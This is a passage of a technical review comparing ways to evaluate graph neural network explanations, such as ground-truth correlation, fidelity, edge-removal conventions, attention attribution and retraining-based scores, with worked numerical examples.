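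This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Proszewska and colleagues attribute the differences between explainers to the explainers themselves, because the GIN is accurate and excluding its wrong predictions barely changes the scores. But a GIN with 0.93 accuracy on PAINS can evidently still have contributions that differ from the rule's. On the full PAINS test set, Shapley value sampling has an AUROC of 0.64 and saliency 0.79. The gap between 0.64 and a perfect score of 1 may be due as much to the network as to the explainer. They do acknowledge as a limitation that they cannot guarantee the model relies only on the intended substructure.

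The exact values depend on deletion, which leaves the GIN with fragments unlike anything in its training data. Some of the disagreement may come from its behaviour on those fragments, as it did when Rasmussen and colleagues deleted chlorine atoms.

### White-box models for continuous targets

None of these benchmarks tests continuous contributions. *WOMBAT* uses masks, Nerini and colleagues divide edges into relevant and irrelevant, and all seven B-XAIC tasks are yes-or-no questions. Proszewska and colleagues leave regression to future work, and *Measuring What Matters* notes that research on attribution methods heavily favours classification. The published white-box results therefore don't indicate what explanation correlation a good explainer should reach on a task like Crippen logP.

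It should be possible to build a white-box model for such a task. The simplest would compute the toy rule from the ethanol example, which adds 0.5 for every carbon and subtracts 2 for every oxygen. The credit conventions agree on such a linear function, but computing it requires no message passing, so the model would test very little that is specific to GNNs.

A network built to implement the Crippen rule would be a harder test. Its message-passing layers could identify each atom's type from its surroundings, and its readout could add up the contributions from the table. CAM would recover the table's values exactly and score 1 against them. A method that replaces atoms would not recover them, because replacing an atom can change the types of its neighbours, as it does in ethanol. The benchmark would therefore need a separate ground truth for each convention.

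## How does it compare with faithfulness measures that need no ground truth?

Most properties that GNNs predict have no known exact rule, so explanation correlation can't be computed for them. The alternative is to change the graph according to the explanation and see how the model's output responds. These tests work on any dataset and check the explanation against the trained model itself, but their results depend heavily on how the evaluator changes the graph.

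### Removing or keeping the highlighted part

The usual measure is fidelity. Let $R$ be the part of a graph $G$ that an explanation highlights, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for $G$. Then

$$\text{Fid}_+=p(G)-p(G\setminus R),\qquad \text{Fid}_-=p(G)-p(R)$$

A large Fid+ means the prediction depended on the highlighted part. A Fid− near zero means this part is enough on its own to reproduce the prediction.

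In the hand-built label-propagation network from the previous section, a node with two neighbours in the first class and one in the second gets a probability of 0.73 for the first class. An explainer might highlight the two first-class edges. Removing them lowers the probability to 0.27, so Fid+ is 0.46. Keeping only them raises it to 0.88, so Fid− is −0.15. Fid− is negative because the third edge was evidence against the prediction. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the absolute difference, which is 0.15. On that measure, the explainer does worse than one that highlights all three edges and gets a perfect 0.

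Highlighting the whole graph always gives a Fid− of 0. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that fidelity ignores the size of an explanation, so redundant explanations tend to score well. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) raises a similar objection and relies mainly on agreement with human annotations instead, but the model may not use what people marked.

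### Graphs unlike the training data

A more serious objection is that the altered graphs may be unlike anything in the training data. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the usual ground truth is a nitro group, which has only two edges. A GNN trained on whole molecules was never given a nitro group by itself, so its output for one may mean little. Amara and colleagues found that a trained GNN's internal representations of the fragments that explain toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and that the GNN classified the fragments as non-toxic. An explanation that marks the right atoms would therefore still get a poor Fid− score.

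Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters by randomly dropping edges from the true motifs, adding others, and checking whether fidelity got worse as the number of wrong edges grew. For Fid+, the rank correlation with the number of wrong edges should be −1. With a GCN, it was −0.92 on BA2Motif, −0.19 on MUTAG, and +0.23 on a task with planted cycles.

Their remedy is to change the graph less. Their version of Fid+ removes each highlighted edge with probability only 0.1, and their version of Fid− keeps each of the other edges with probability 0.9. Both average over 50 random samples. In seven of eight combinations of dataset and architecture, the rank correlations then had the right sign and an absolute value of at least 0.99. In the eighth, a GIN on a task with planted grids, every fidelity measure improved as the explanations got worse.

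Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly on that task. But the exception also points to a weakness in the test, which uses agreement with the planted motif to evaluate a measure of the model's behaviour. If the GIN does not use the grid, fidelity may be accurate even though it disagrees with the planted motif.

They also prove that if a small part of each graph explains the labels of a two-class task, then under certain conditions an equally small part explains the predictions of any sufficiently accurate classifier. "Explains" has a statistical meaning here. A part explains a prediction if, once we know that the part is present, the rest of the graph carries almost no further information about the predicted label. By this definition, the house explains the predictions of the edge-counting classifier for BA2Motif, because that classifier predicts "house" for every graph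 in the dataset that contains one, even though it does not detect houses. The theorem therefore does not show that a model uses the rule that determines the labels.

Random removals also produce unusual graphs, so they make a useful control. *Measuring What Matters* removes edges in order of attribution until the prediction changes, for up to 100 steps. For features, it substitutes values from a reference case with a different prediction. Its "pertinence" score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more than a random order does.

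The paper compares eight explainers on ten tasks, with about two million explanations in total. For node classification, gradient times input had a pertinence of 0.94 for features and 0.86 for edges, almost the same as integrated gradients. GNNExplainer scored 0.90 for features but only 0.54 for edges. GraphMask, which learns which messages the network doesn't need, scored 0.52 for features and 0.43 for edges. A value below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than random, because ties count against the explainer.

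The paper recommends gradient times input for most tasks because it is nearly as good as integrated gradients and much faster. That advice may not hold for every network. On the *WOMBAT* networks, gradient times input dropped to chance level after a readout change that did not alter any decision.

### What does it mean to remove an edge?

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove even a single edge: deleting it and blocking the message it carries. Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 3 and 6 from its neighbours, which gives 4. If we delete the first two edges, only one neighbour is left and the average rises to 6. If we block the first two messages by setting them to zero, we still divide by three and the average falls to 2. A GIN adds up the messages instead of averaging them, so the result is 6 either way.

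Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to build one edge ranking for each of the two kinds of removal, then scored both rankings under both kinds. They had 11 usable combinations of a dataset and a model, which was either a GCN or GATv2 (a revised graph attention network). In ten of them, the advantage of one ranking over the other depended on the kind of removal used for scoring. In nine, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to produce it. An explainer can therefore score higher because it shares a convention with its evaluator, as it can when a benchmark's ground truth uses the same credit convention.

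### Correlating attributions with changes in the output

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* uses the same formula as explanation correlation, but takes the reference values from the model. For each edge $e$ that can affect a node's prediction, its faithfulness test weakens that edge alone and records the fall in the predicted class's probability, $\delta_e$. It then calculates the Pearson correlation $r(a,\delta)$ between the attributions and these falls. If $\delta$ stands in for the model's own contributions $m$, this correlation estimates $r(a,m)$ instead of $r(a,g)$.

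The paper's explainer, GATT, is for networks that use attention. It multiplies an edge's attention weight by the weights applied to its message later on the way to the target node, then adds up these products over all routes. In one two-layer example, an edge into the target has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first-layer message then passes through the target's self-connection in the second layer, which also has a weight of 0.25. GATT gives the edge 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas the plain average of its two weights is 0.575.

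The table shows $r(a,\delta)$ for two-layer networks on citation data, with 100 target nodes per dataset.

| Network and dataset | GATT | Averaged attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Cora | 0.847 | 0.176 | −0.006 |
| GAT, Citeseer | 0.852 | 0.310 | 0.001 |
| GAT, Pubmed | 0.881 | 0.165 | −0.006 |
| GAT, Arxiv | 0.779 | 0.079 | 0.001 |
| GATv2, Cora | 0.104 | 0.012 | −0.004 |
| GATv2, Arxiv | 0.055 | −0.059 | 0.003 |

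GATT and the plain average use the same attention weights from GAT, so the large difference between their results comes entirely from how they combine those weights. For GATv2, the correlations are low even with GATT, so its scores are not proportional to the size of each edge's effect. On Cora, though, these scores still predict which edges will change the predicted class, with an AUROC of 0.96.

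The test sets an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax, the step that converts scores into weights that sum to 1. It does not delete the edge, because that could produce graphs unlike the training data. An edge with a score of zero still has a positive weight. If three neighbours have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.79, which falls to 0.33 when its score is set to zero. Setting either of the other scores to zero changes nothing, and an edge with a negative score would gain weight. Edges with high attention scores therefore change the most, which probably favours attributions built from attention weights.

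A single-edge test also misses redundancy. Edges that can replace each other get a $\delta$ near zero because the test changes only one at a time, as happens with the atoms of a molecule with two benzene rings.

The paper also reports agreement with a ground truth, but only on synthetic graphs. In the infection task with a three-layer GAT, the AUROC was 0.998 for GATT and 0.879 for averaged attention. The paper reports $r(a,\delta)$ on other datasets, so the results don't show how the two measures compare on the same model.

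### Why faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable

Since so many choices affect these measures, one can rate an explanation faithful while another rates it unfaithful. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that the common metrics all average the change in the model's output over a set of permitted modifications, either to the explanation or to the rest of the graph. They prove that for some models and graphs, using a different set of modifications can shift the score by as much as the scale allows.

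They also compared three GNNs that produce explanations along with their predictions, two of which were LECI and GSAT. When the permitted changes included replacing the rest of the graph with that of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. When the only permitted change was removing a fixed number of edges at random, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than this reversal in ranking.

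Fid+ can also fail to penalise irrelevant edges in an explanation. If a one-layer GNN classifies the node at one end of a chain, only the edge next to that node can affect the prediction. An explanation that consists of this edge has the same Fid+ as one that adds half of the chain, because removing either one cuts the node off from its only neighbour. Comparison with a ground-truth mask would distinguish the two. Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead, so that irrelevant edges lower the score. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while the robust version of Fid+ rose only from 18 to 21.

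A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Some GNNs never give the same state to two different neighbourhoods, so everything within reach of a prediction affects it at least slightly. If a faithful explanation must contain everything that matters and nothing else, then for these GNNs it is the entire neighbourhood, or the whole graph in graph classification, whatever the trained weights. This result applies to explanations that either include or exclude each edge. Attributions can avoid the problem by giving tiny scores to edges with tiny effects, which is an argument for correlating scores instead of comparing subgraphs.

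### Explanations unrelated to the decision

Self-explainable GNNs have an extractor that selects part of the graph and a classifier that receives only that part. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that several models of this type can be perfectly accurate while selecting parts unrelated to the label, so the design does not guarantee that the selected part is the reason for the prediction.

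In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor counts them and passes the classifier the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise. The classifier then predicts the label from that node's colour. The explanation is a single node that occurs in every graph, and it doesn't show the extractor's counting.

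Suppose a graph has five red and three blue nodes, so the extractor selects the green node as the explanation. If we keep only that node, no red or blue nodes remain, which counts as a tie. The extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same, so Fid− is a perfect 0. Removing edges has no effect either, because only the numbers of nodes matter. But keeping the green node together with the three blue ones reverses the prediction, which shows that the green node was not the reason for the original prediction.

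To test existing metrics, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give irrelevant explanations and measured what share of those explanations each metric rejected. On the coloured graphs, Fid− rejected 12% to 32%, depending on the model, and the sufficiency metric from the 2025 paper rejected at most 3%. On MUTAG, the sufficiency metric rejected 99%, but Fid+ rejected only 4% to 5%. A metric that works well on one dataset can miss nearly every bad explanation on another.

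Their own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test, samples subgraphs of the full graph that contain the explanation and records the largest change in the prediction. With 50 samples per explanation, it rejected about half of the irrelevant explanations on the coloured graphs and 94% to 97% on MUTAG. It can reject a faithful explanation just because one sampled graph is unusual. It also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that already contains everything relevant.

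Such explanations also arose in ordinary training. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs, one model was 87% accurate, but its explanations highlighted background pixels. The new test rejected 99.5% of these explanations, and their AUROC against the ground truth was only 0.43, so both kinds of measure detected the failure. In another experiment, the team trained models to give explanations that closely matched a human-defined ground truth while their predictions also relied on other attributes, and a score against ground truth cannot detect that reliance.

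### Training again after the removal

GInX-Eval, a procedure by Amara and colleagues, lets the model adapt to unusual graphs. It removes the 10% of edges that an explainer ranks highest, then the top 20%, and so on, from both the training and test graphs. At each level, it trains the model further on the reduced graphs and measures its test accuracy. A sharp fall in accuracy means the removed edges carried information the model could not replace.

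The procedure was tested on graphs that contain either a house or a grid motif. Without further training, removing the irrelevant edges first still reduced accuracy. With further training, removing them first did not reduce accuracy, while removing the true motif reduced it sharply after the first 10% of edges.

Amara and colleagues applied the procedure to real explainers and found that GNNExplainer did well, while integrated gradients, GradCAM and occlusion did no better than random. *Measuring What Matters* found nearly the opposite for edges. The two studies used different datasets and architectures. They also measured different things, because a model that has been trained further is no longer the one the explainer described. Suppose patterns P and Q always occur together and the original model uses only Q. A faithful explainer marks Q. When Q is removed, the model can learn to use P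 instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation looks uninformative. The procedure also separates good explanations from bad ones less clearly than the house-and-grid test suggests, since on all but one dataset, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the ground truth.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, move further from the original model by training a new GNN with a penalty that discourages it from responding to nodes the explanation leaves out. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight. The Explanation Generalization Score is the relative gain in performance over a GNN trained without the penalty. If balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.77, the score is 10%.

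Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models across their experiments. With ground-truth explanations and GAT, the gains ranged from 0.01% to 10.58% for two of the properties they varied in each dataset, such as molecular weight and the number of rotatable bonds. Explanations from real explainers produced smaller gains, and gradient times input had negative scores on two of the four molecular-weight splits of a mutagenicity dataset. The scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the maximum over several test sets.

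On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because the procedure summarises each explainer's output as one typical subgraph, which was often a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and the penalty had no effect.

This score needs no ground truth, but it is closer in purpose to explanation correlation than to fidelity. An explanation scores well if it identifies the part of the graph that determines the label under changing conditions. If the original model relied on a shortcut, an explanation that accurately describes the shortcut should score badly.

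### When the two kinds of measure agree or conflict

The edge-counting classifier for BA2Motif, which has a threshold of 2.04 for the average degree, shows that both kinds of measure can be wrong at once. An explainer that marks the house agrees perfectly with the ground truth. It also gets an excellent Fid+ score, because removing the house's six edges lowers the average degree from 2.08 to 1.6 and changes the prediction. But removing any single edge lowers the average to 2 and also changes the prediction, which only a comparison with random edges would reveal.

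Fid− depends on whether the software keeps the other 20 nodes in the graph without edges or drops them. If it keeps them, the average degree is 0.48 and the prediction changes. If it drops them, the average degree is 2.4 and the house seems to be sufficient.

With suitable controls, the two kinds of measure can be used together to assess how closely the model follows the rule. The bound on three correlations applies to any of the three, so if $\delta$ is a good measure of the model's contributions, $r(a,g)$ and $r(a,\delta)$ constrain the correlation between those contributions and the rule's. With values of 0.95 and 0.9, that correlation must be at least 0.72.

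If an explanation's correlation is 0.95 with either the rule or the output changes and 0.2 with the other, the model's correlation with the rule is at most 0.50. An explanation that agrees only with the rule has reproduced it without describing the model. One that agrees only with the output changes has probably exposed a shortcut, and its low explanation correlation counts in the explainer's favor. When both correlations are low, the model may or may not have learned the rule.

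A conflict can also come from how the evaluator removes parts of the input. Rasmussen and colleagues' logP model had learned the chlorine atom's effect, but a positive score for that atom would agree with the rule and conflict with a deletion test. Where a rule exists, one can check for this by correlating $\delta$ with $g$, as with the atom replacements described earlier, and repeating the calculation with another kind of removal. If the correlation changes greatly, the conflict reflects the removal method more than the model.
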